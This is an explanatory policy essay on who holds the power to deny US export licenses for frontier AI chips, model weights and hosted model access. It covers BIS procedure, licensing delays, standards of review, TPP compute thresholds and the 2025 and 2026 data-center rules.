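# Who should hold the power to deny licenses for frontier AI exports and large computing deployments

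## What AI export and computing licenses control

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods don't need one, but governments require one for weapons and for "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has applied this requirement to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied the same body of law to two frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each extension gives someone in government the power to deny permission, and people disagree about whether that power should belong to a permanent agency that follows fixed procedures or to a senior officeholder such as a cabinet secretary or the president.

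The American rules matter well beyond America because US companies design most of the controlled chips and build most of the frontier models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the EAR cover items of US origin, items exported from the United States, foreign-made items with more than a minimal share of American content, and certain foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of American technology or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US license.

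### One shipment, from classification to answer

Suppose a server maker in Texas agrees to sell servers containing two thousand Nvidia H200 chips to a Malaysian company that runs a data center near Kuala Lumpur.

The exporter first classifies the goods using the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains and which covers more than 3,000 items, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the regulators' measure of computing power.

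Whether a license is required also depends on the destination and the buyer. A license requirement makes an export, transfer or use unlawful without prior government permission. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that until November 2026, the requirement for these chips covered about 40 countries. It also applied to companies anywhere in the world with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's group of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Malaysia was not among the 40, so in October a Malaysian-owned buyer could ordinarily have received the chips without a license. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there run a higher risk of diversion to prohibited users.

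The exporter then checks whether anything removes the license requirement. An American-owned data center in Malaysia would be exempt if the supplier sent BIS monthly reports. A license exception may also apply. This is a standing permission in the regulations to ship without applying for a license when stated conditions are met. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), one exception, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets a private company abroad receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train an AI model. The Malaysian buyer cannot use this exception because it wants to run AI on its chips.

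An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS electronically, listing the items, their quantity and value, every party to the sale and the intended use. BIS usually refers the application to the Defense, State and Energy departments, each of which can recommend approval, approval with conditions or denial. If they agree, BIS issues the license or tells the applicant that it intends to deny the application. If they disagree, the case moves up through an interagency appeal process.

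License reviewers sometimes start with a policy that favors denial. The stated policy for the Malaysian sale is case-by-case review, which favors neither outcome. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the factors: the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the quality of the destination's own export controls, and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. A presumption of denial is a stated policy of refusing applications of a given kind unless the applicant shows special reasons. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, set one for data-center chips going to China. A presumption means that whoever wrote the rule has decided most cases before anyone applies, while case-by-case review leaves the decision to whoever handles the file and anyone able to pressure them.

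A license permits a sale but does not require it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that licensing records released by a House committee chairman showed Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then. Approval totals are therefore a poor measure of how many chips reached China.

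### License requirements without a list entry

An item can need a license even when the control list does not mention it. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and individuals who may not receive American items without a license. The EAR also contain "catch-all" rules, which require a license for any item that the exporter knows will help to make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking how the item will be used.

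BIS can impose a license requirement fastest through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a specified kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking, and the letter may be confidential. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

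A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The EAR treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a chip design company in California shows controlled design files to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, it has exported them to China. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

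### Four things a government may license

American law treats chips, the remote use of chips, model weights and access to a hosted model very differently, and the legal basis for controlling them weakens roughly in that order.

People argue about which chip sales to allow, but hardly anyone disputes that BIS has the authority to decide. Chips are physical goods with entries on the control list, and two administrations have licensed them. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it kept the older chip controls in place, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports.

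Remote use of chips means renting computing power in somebody else's data center and receiving the results over a network, without ever taking possession of the hardware. For years BIS advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for large foreign data centers that serve Chinese and other D:5 companies. A regulation now plainly covers the practice, but it is less certain that the statute supports all of the regulation. WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. The bill has not become law.

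Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Export law can handle weights fairly easily, because a file of weights can cross a border or pass to a foreign employee much as a blueprint can. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. At the time, BIS believed that no existing model met the test. The rule never came into practical force, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The EAR can still cover closed weights as technology, but no list entry requires a license for them worldwide. A developer needs a license only where an end-use rule, a prohibited recipient,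 an embargoed destination or an "is informed" letter triggers the requirement. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download generally fall outside the EAR, so export licensing can do little to control an open-weight model after its release.

The last object is the use of a model that stays on its developer's servers. When a user in Paris types a prompt, the model runs on the developer's machines and returns an answer, but the weights never move. The legal question is whether the answer, or the access, is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access is not. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release. A user of a hosted model sees neither weights nor source code.

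Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the EAR exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to source code. If the possibility of extracting source code this way does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. Rozenshtein raises a different theory, based on the EAR's definition of technology as information "necessary" for the development or use of controlled items. Under that definition, an answer that helps an adversary build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. The theory fits particular dangerous answers but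 is much harder to apply to all foreign access to a model, and Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to show that the developer's filters cannot block the dangerous answers.

The case against coverage looks stronger on the text of the regulations, but on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain a license before giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A company that doubts the government's authority must decide whether to risk prosecution before a court rules. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the copy of the letter described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Anthropic complied within hours.

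### Exporting, deploying at home and training

Federal law currently requires a license for some exports, but it has no license requirement specifically for training a frontier model in the United States or releasing one to Americans.

The administration has disclaimed in writing the power to license domestic releases of AI models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for developing or releasing AI models. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without an existing statute or a new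 act of Congress.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes the view that the word "voluntary" no longer describes the practice. Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also writes of de facto licensing, and noted in mid-October that the administration had still not published the framework. This view has some merit. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, although no statute obliged it to seek approval. The export rules can also affect domestic users. An order about foreign nationals cut off Americans too, because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

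Training is even less restricted. Under a 2023 order from President Biden, developers of the largest models had to report on their training runs but did not need permission, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Institute for Law & AI considered whether the government could create a partial training license by allocating chips only to approved companies under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industrial supplies. The institute called the idea unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely; no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The current exception involves training for foreign customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, a license may be necessary when a data center abroad uses controlled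 chips to train models for Chinese companies. The legal basis is still control over the exported chip, and the training is covered as a use of that chip.

### The officials involved

Several parts of the federal government have a hand in these decisions, and they come to them with different jobs.

- BIS writes the EAR, receives license applications and issues the answers.
- The Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, also promotes American business abroad, and its secretary can intervene in person, as Lutnick did in June.
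- The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, reviews applications for military risk.
- The State Department weighs relations with the destination country and separately licenses the export of weapons.
- The Energy Department contributes its knowledge of nuclear weapons and supercomputing.
- The Treasury Department runs financial sanctions and, under the June 2 order, shares the lead on the voluntary framework for frontier models.
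- The National Security Council, in the White House, coordinates the departments on the president's behalf.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests frontier models before release with their developers' consent but has no power to block them.

CAISI has experience testing frontier models, and its access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models began in 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. But BIS and the Commerce Secretary hold the legal power to require a license for a model. BIS also does not always write the rules it issues. It announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, neither of which issues licenses under the EAR. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that the departments had split over whether to issue the rule at all. Who decides if BIS would grant a license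 and the Defense Department would refuse it, or if the White House wants a control that BIS does not?

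## The parts of a power to deny

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would grant a license and the Defense Department would refuse it, the dispute moves up through a series of committees. *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers license applications, gives BIS 9 days to check an application and refer it to the reviewing departments, which then have 30 days to recommend an answer. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A dissatisfied department has 5 days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes within 11 days. It then has 5 days to appeal to a board under the Commerce Secretary, which also votes within 11 days, and a final 5 days to appeal to the president. These periods add up to 90 days, BIS's deadline for resolving an application or referring it to the president.

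The power to deny is the legal authority to refuse, suspend or withdraw permission for a particular transaction, deployment or model. Nobody in this process holds all of it. A legislature can divide it into at least nine parts and assign each separately.

| Part of the power | How American rules assign it for a chip export |
|---|---|
| Who may start a case | The exporter, by applying; BIS, by sending an "is informed" letter or reopening a license |
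| Who finds the facts | The exporter supplies documents; BIS and the reviewing departments add intelligence and occasional checks on the buyer |
| What standard applies | The review policy for that item and destination |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The exporter, under a presumption of denial; neither side clearly, under case-by-case review |
| Who decides | BIS if the departments agree; otherwise the committees and ultimately the president |
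| What happens if nobody decides | A silent department counts as having no objection; a silent BIS leaves the exporter without a license |
| How long the answer lasts | Generally four years for a license; no fixed term for a refusal |
| Whether the decider gives reasons | BIS must give them for a refusal, as far as national security allows |
| Who may reverse the decision | The under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, on appeal |

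Changing any of these parts, such as fact-finding, can change outcomes even if the same person keeps the final say. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and users in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. The bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every advance check. So even an official with an unlimited right to refuse depends heavily on what exporters and intelligence agencies report.

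The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. The Commerce Department also licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth, and the secretary must presume that an applicant will obey the law unless he has "specific, credible evidence to the contrary" (Code of Federal Regulations, *License grant or denial*, 2020). *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the opposite arrangement for frontier models, in which a developer would have to demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before receiving permission. Inconclusive evidence would therefore leave the AI developer without permission, though a satellite company in the same position would get its license. Testing often cannot settle how dangerous a new model is, so the burden of proof could decide many frontier model applications.

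### Denial, conditions, revocation and bans

When BIS decides to deny a license, it must notify the exporter by letter within five days that it intends to do so. The letter gives the legal basis, the specific reasons for the decision as far as secrecy permits, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. The exporter has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the exporter that it has changed its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the exporter then has 45 days to appeal.

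Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, the appeal goes to the under secretary, whose decision is final. He must answer in writing, with reasons, but has no deadline beyond "a reasonable time".

BIS rarely issues formal denials. In fiscal 2023, it denied 2 percent of 37,943 applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025), and approved 85 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Counting denials therefore misses most of the ways the government can stop a sale.

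A conditional license permits a sale on stated terms. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the terms BIS set in January 2026 for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the sales will not materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China will not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to American users. They must also disclose who will use the chips remotely.

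Conditions that a company cannot accept amount to a refusal, but a company that withdraws has no denial to appeal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investment in American businesses, is a useful comparison. In 2025, companies abandoned seven deals after CFIUS either found no adequate safeguards or proposed safeguards that they rejected, while the president formally prohibited two, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*.

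Revocation withdraws an existing permission. In one respect, a license holder has less protection than an applicant, because BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice. It can order the return of goods in transit. BIS can also withdraw broader permissions. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, BIS removed three Chinese facilities from a program that let approved buyers receive certain items without individual licenses.

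An emergency order can immediately suspend or restrict activity, including activity that never needed a license. Anthropic, for example, had served foreign users without a license until Lutnick's letter of June 12. The argument for such an order is that harm might occur before officials could finish an ordinary review. That justifies acting quickly but not restricting the activity indefinitely, so a statute could set an expiry date for the order or require a prompt hearing.

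An official who writes a rule banning or restricting a whole class of transactions can stop thousands of them without examining individual buyers or denying any applications. In September 2025, for example, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business at least 50 percent owned by those companies. The rule took effect immediately, though BIS later suspended it.

### Delay at BIS in 2025 and 2026

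An exporter may not ship while its application is pending or after BIS has denied it. A denial, however, comes with a letter, a statement of reasons and a right of appeal, none of which the exporter has while it waits for a decision.

BIS and its critics both call the 90-day limit "statutory", which overstates its legal force. The export statute before ECRA required the Commerce Department to issue or deny a license within 60 days if no other department needed to see the application. ECRA contains only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with a 1995 executive order. The 90-day limit comes from that order and from BIS's own regulation, which pauses the count in certain circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the exporter to answer questions. The exporter does not automatically receive a license when the time runs out.

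BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023. Its annual report gives averages of 60 days for calendar 2024 and 62 days for 2025, so most of the increase came before the second Trump administration. BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Transport Topics that a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications between 2024 and 2025 partly explained the lower output.

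Exporters report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 technology exporters between January and March 2026. Its report, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, found that 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33 percent reported at least 300. Only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, surveyed 31 firms in July. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 66 percent had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent for one to two years.

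The official average and the surveys can both be accurate, because BIS's average covers only the applications it has decided. Suppose it receives 100 applications, decides 80 in 50 days each, and leaves 20 unanswered for a year. Its average for that year is still 50 days.

The surveys also have narrower and less neutral samples. About two-thirds of the CSIS respondents were semiconductor firms, whereas BIS licenses everything from firearms to supercomputers. Trade associations distributed the CSIS survey, and CSIS acknowledges that firms with bad experiences had more reason to answer. The surveys are good evidence that some exporters face very long delays, but they cannot show how common those delays are across all applications.

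The delays extend beyond China. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association reported waiting an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. In the CSIS survey, firms with China as a main export market reported a median of 210 days, against 135 days for the others, but the first group had only 20 firms and the second only seven.

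A staff shortage can delay licenses without anyone choosing to refuse them. Turnover among BIS's rulemaking and licensing staff was nearly 20 percent in about a year, according to Transport Topics. But understaffing cannot explain all of the delay, some of which looks deliberate. Early in 2025, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted for months, according to the same report. Several firms later told CSIS that their China applications had stalled at final approval while BIS leaders considered policy.

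Malay Mail reports that in August 2025 one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The Commerce Department responded that BIS would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raised serious national security questions. This is a reason to deny more applications, but it does not explain why BIS would leave them unanswered. Delay has the same effect as denial once the buyer goes elsewhere. Of the firms that answered Zheng's question about the effects of delay, 73 percent said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors.

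### Formal and effective holders

ECRA gives the formal power to the Commerce Secretary, who acts "on behalf of the President" under the U.S. Code. BIS makes ordinary licensing decisions under its regulations, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler has a defined role only when an exporter appeals.

Several people told Transport Topics that Kessler has nevertheless insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. One current and two former BIS employees said in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) that he personally screens every application. Some of Transport Topics' sources said that Lutnick often demands the final word, but a person familiar with the bureau's operations called this false.

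The person who effectively holds the power to deny a license is the one whose change of mind would change the result. A licensing officer's switch from approval to refusal makes no difference if Kessler would have blocked the license anyway, but Kessler holds the effective power if his change of mind would release it. According to people who spoke to Transport Topics, Kessler told companies that complained about delays to simply call him to have a license approved. If their account is accurate, he holds the effective power, and an exporter's appeal goes to the official who was responsible for the original refusal.

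The test needs to cover changes in both directions. When several officials have a veto, any one of them can turn an approval into a refusal, but reversing a refusal may require all of them. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for its H20 chip, and Lutnick confirmed that sales would be allowed. Despite his public support, BIS had still issued no licenses by the start of August.

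Sometimes another government holds the effective veto. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has approved imports of foreign chips selectively, sometimes only if buyers also purchase Chinese ones. This may help explain why the Nvidia and AMD chips approved for export had not shipped by May 2026, and for some of those sales Beijing's decision may have mattered more than Washington's.

The test is harder to apply when officials act on a guess about what their superiors want. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026 and co-wrote the CSIS survey report, told WXXI News that the bureau's leaders were unsure of the administration's direction on China. If she is right, a clear instruction from the White House could lead Kessler to release many of the applications he is holding, even though nobody there ordered him to hold them. Presidents have also directed chip decisions openly.

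### Three versions of one standard

The current BIS employee who described Kessler's screening to WXXI News said, "There is no good pattern or analysis." How predictable a decision is depends partly on how much judgment the legal standard allows, for example in a rule intended to keep large amounts of computing power away from the Chinese military.

In one version, BIS must refuse any order whose total TPP exceeds a set threshold. An exporter can work out before applying whether an order is over the threshold, and a senior official cannot easily make an exception for a friend. But companies can design products that fall just below the threshold. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market with an estimated sixth of the H200's computing power, and American companies could export it without a license until BIS restricted it in 2025.

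Buyers can also divide their orders. Tang and Tran describe a similar problem with remote computing, where a customer could split one large job across about ten clusters of chips. To catch this, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower, which could expose ordinary researchers and startups to closer monitoring. A computing threshold also cannot address dangers that require very little computing power.

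Another version sets a presumption that BIS will refuse an order above the threshold unless the exporter shows that the Chinese military will not gain access. Most exporters can still predict the answer, and BIS can approve an unusual but harmless order. But somebody must decide how much evidence is enough. Below the threshold, BIS could presume approval but still refuse a small, suspicious order if it had evidence against the buyer. Governments can also change presumptions quickly. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review, although the chip itself had not changed.

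Under the broadest version, BIS must refuse any order that is "contrary to national security". This lets officials respond to a new smuggling route or a new use of AI without rewriting the rule. But exporters cannot easily predict BIS's decisions, and two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same file. It is also hard to prove that an official used the standard as an excuse for something else.

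Licenses for companies on the Entity List illustrate how much outcomes can change when officials have discretion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 such licenses, while BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. That is a drop from about 500 a year to a rate of about 20 a year. BIS presents the figures to praise the new administration and does not give the number of applications, so they don't measure the change in approval rates. Still, such a large drop suggests that officials were judging applications very differently.

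A statute could combine these standards, with a threshold to determine who must apply, a presumption to settle common cases, and the national security standard for exceptions. It could require a named official to justify each exception in writing. The government would then keep some ability to respond to new risks without making every routine sale unpredictable.

### A 5,000-chip order under two defaults

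Suppose a Thai company orders 5,000 H200 chips from an American supplier for a data center near Bangkok. The supplier applies for a license, and the buyer's financing will expire after 120 days. A Defense Department analyst suspects that a Chinese company secretly controls the buyer, but his only evidence is that the two companies share a director and an address. He needs a month to investigate and has 40 other files to read.

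If an application is approved automatically after 90 days without a decision, the analyst must find enough evidence and persuade BIS to act before the deadline, while the supplier only has to wait. Officials could protect themselves by asking questions that pause the deadline or by denying the application on day 89 as a precaution. But a denial would at least give the supplier reasons and a right of appeal.

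If no answer counts as a refusal, the analyst and BIS can stop the sale by doing nothing. The financing expires on day 120, and no one has to sign a denial. To avoid this, the supplier must give officials a reason to act. It might provide the buyer's ownership records, accept inspections or reduce the order to 2,000 chips. Some of these concessions would improve security. But an official who wants an unrelated favor would have the same leverage as one with a genuine concern.

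The supplier might also look for someone with influence. Several companies told CSIS they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones.

A backlog makes the default more important. Suppose BIS receives 100 similar applications, five of which would send chips to a prohibited user, and officials can finish only 60 before the deadline. If the other 40 are a representative sample, two are dangerous and 38 are harmless. Approving the unfinished applications by default would let the two dangerous orders ship, while refusing them would block the 38 harmless ones. In practice, officials may finish the easy cases first, which would leave more than two dangerous orders in the backlog.

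Whether an unanswered license application should count as approved or refused depends partly on which mistake the government can correct. An exporter can apply again after a refusal, although it may have lost its customer by then. A government can rarely recover 5,000 chips that have gone to the wrong user. This is a good argument for treating unanswered applications as refused when the product is hardware. The argument is weaker for access to a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw access within hours, although this cannot undo harm that a user has already caused.

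American export licensing uses both defaults at different stages. If the Defense Department gives no recommendation within 30 days of receiving the Thai application, BIS treats the department as having no objection, so the analyst's silence helps the supplier. But if BIS then fails to answer, the supplier still has no license.

The satellite rule offers a compromise. If the Commerce Secretary has not answered within 60 days, the applicant can request the license. The Secretary must then grant it within three days unless the two agree to extend the review or the Secretary finds specific, credible evidence that the applicant will not comply. Under the same rule, the supplier in the Thai order could demand an answer on day 60, and unless it agreed to wait longer, an official would have to decide by day 63 whether a shared director and a shared address were enough to refuse the license.

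## Licensing large computing deployments

Suppose an official approves the Thai order, and the 5,000 H200 chips reach the data center near Bangkok. The licensing body's work is not largely finished at this point, as it would be with most goods, because AI chips stay in use for years and the facts behind the approval can change without anyone moving a chip. In the first year, the operator might rent its capacity to Thai banks and hospitals. In the second, a Singapore software company rents 1,000 of the chips, and a few months later a Chinese company buys that company. The Chinese company can now use 1,000 H200s, although the supplier, the operator and BIS all acted honestly.

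Until November 2026, the Chinese company could generally have rented the chips directly. BIS advised in January 2009 that rented computing power fell outside the EAR and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But BIS also warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

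To control a data center, a licensing body has to keep overseeing it after the chips arrive. It needs a size threshold for reviewing customers, because many customers rent computing power and most rent very little. It has to trace who owns the larger ones, including parent companies in other countries. To learn about new customers and owners, it needs regular reports and a way to check them. Its licenses should also expire, so that operators must periodically show that the original facts still hold.

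Revocation is also harder to enforce, because BIS cannot switch off chips in Bangkok. It can refuse the operator's next order, add the company to the Entity List or seek penalties, but these threats work well only against an operator that still wants more chips.

### From TPP to chips

The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips being counted. A technical note to control list entry 3A090 gives the formula for a single chip:

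TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. If a chip gets different results at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's specifications for the server version of its H100 chip list 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the speed. TPP excludes the shortcut, so the relevant speed is 989.5 trillion. Nvidia already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so there is no need to double the figure again:

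989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The H200 has the same processing speed, so the result is the same. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 chips. Rounding each chip up to 16,000 TPP gives that number.

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 36,000 TPP. About 333 of them reach the threshold and would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Unlike a limit on the number of chips, a limit in TPP does not loosen as chips get faster, but inspectors have to find smaller clusters with each generation.

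The threshold is low compared with the computing power a company needs to train a frontier model. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, a common assumption, the chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount the AI Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on running models, adapting existing ones and conducting experiments, all of which a laboratory can do with hundreds of chips.

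TPP is a less reliable guide to those activities, however, because it does not measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has much more and faster memory, which helps it run large models. When BIS (2026) relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China in January, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP, but the November threshold uses TPP alone.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, and gave most companies until May 15 to comply. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement depending on where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

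Buyers from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive almost unlimited numbers of chips in allied countries. Buyers from China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial. Buyers from all other countries were in a middle tier with quotas. Gibson Dunn notes that this tier included some members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore, because American officials believed that these governments did not yet have strong enough export controls.

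| Limit | TPP | H100 chips | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: yearly amount that one middle-tier company could receive without a license | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 | about 750 |
| Diffusion Rule: allocation for one middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 | about 21,900 |
| November 2026 rule: access for companies from listed countries | 12,000,000 | about 758 | about 333 |

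BIS would presume approval until a country reached its allocation and presume denial afterward. A government could raise its allocation by up to 100 percent by making security commitments to the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The quotas would have given BIS something to bargain with, but BIS could also have refused a harmless buyer because other companies in the buyer's country had ordered first.

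Large operators could avoid the country quotas through the authorized data center program, which BIS had created in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS planned to approve operators only after a "thorough" review of their customers and security, and that it wanted assurances from the host government. The Diffusion Rule divided the program in two. Companies from the United States and its 18 allies could get one authorization for data centers in many countries, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those 19 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Middle-tier companies needed a separate authorization for each country, with caps intended to keep their clusters about a year behind those used to train the most advanced models.

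Authorized operators had continuing obligations. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, required those with the broader authorization to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. BIS could respond with new conditions. Middle-tier companies had to meet ownership, staff and physical security requirements and submit to audits. In effect, BIS would have licensed the operator and its facilities instead of examining each shipment.

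The rule's control on model weights went further than its control on chips. It covered closed models trained anywhere on controlled chips, including models trained by companies with no other American connection. BIS would presume approval for exports of these weights to allies and denial for exports to everyone else. Gibson Dunn doubted that foreign developers would know that BIS claimed this authority, and thought that BIS's rules on foreign-made products already went beyond what it could enforce.

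The chip industry objected mainly to the quotas. Its trade association told BIS that the rule covered a wide range of ordinary computing products, regardless of their use or the size of the customer's cluster (SIA, 2025). The complaint about breadth is fair, despite the association's obvious interest in selling more chips. A hospital group ordering 2,000 H100s would have exceeded the yearly amount available without a license.

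BIS said in May 2025 that it would replace the rule and not enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies had to work out which parts they could safely ignore. On May 31, 2026, BIS had to issue guidance explaining that a company with a Chinese parent still needed a license anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November, removing the country tiers, the quotas, the control on weights and the program for authorized data centers.

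### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls through data centers in third countries. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments and considers changes.

A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a restricted company. A restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, Russia or Iran. The requirement applies equally in France and Thailand. It depends on how much computing power restricted companies can use, not on the size of the data center. A supplier therefore needs a license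 for a site that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, but this provision does not require one for a site with 100,000 H100s and no restricted customers.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule let a company receive more than twice as much without a license. But the older threshold limited the chips an ordinary company could buy in a year, while the newer one limits what Chinese and other restricted companies can use remotely.

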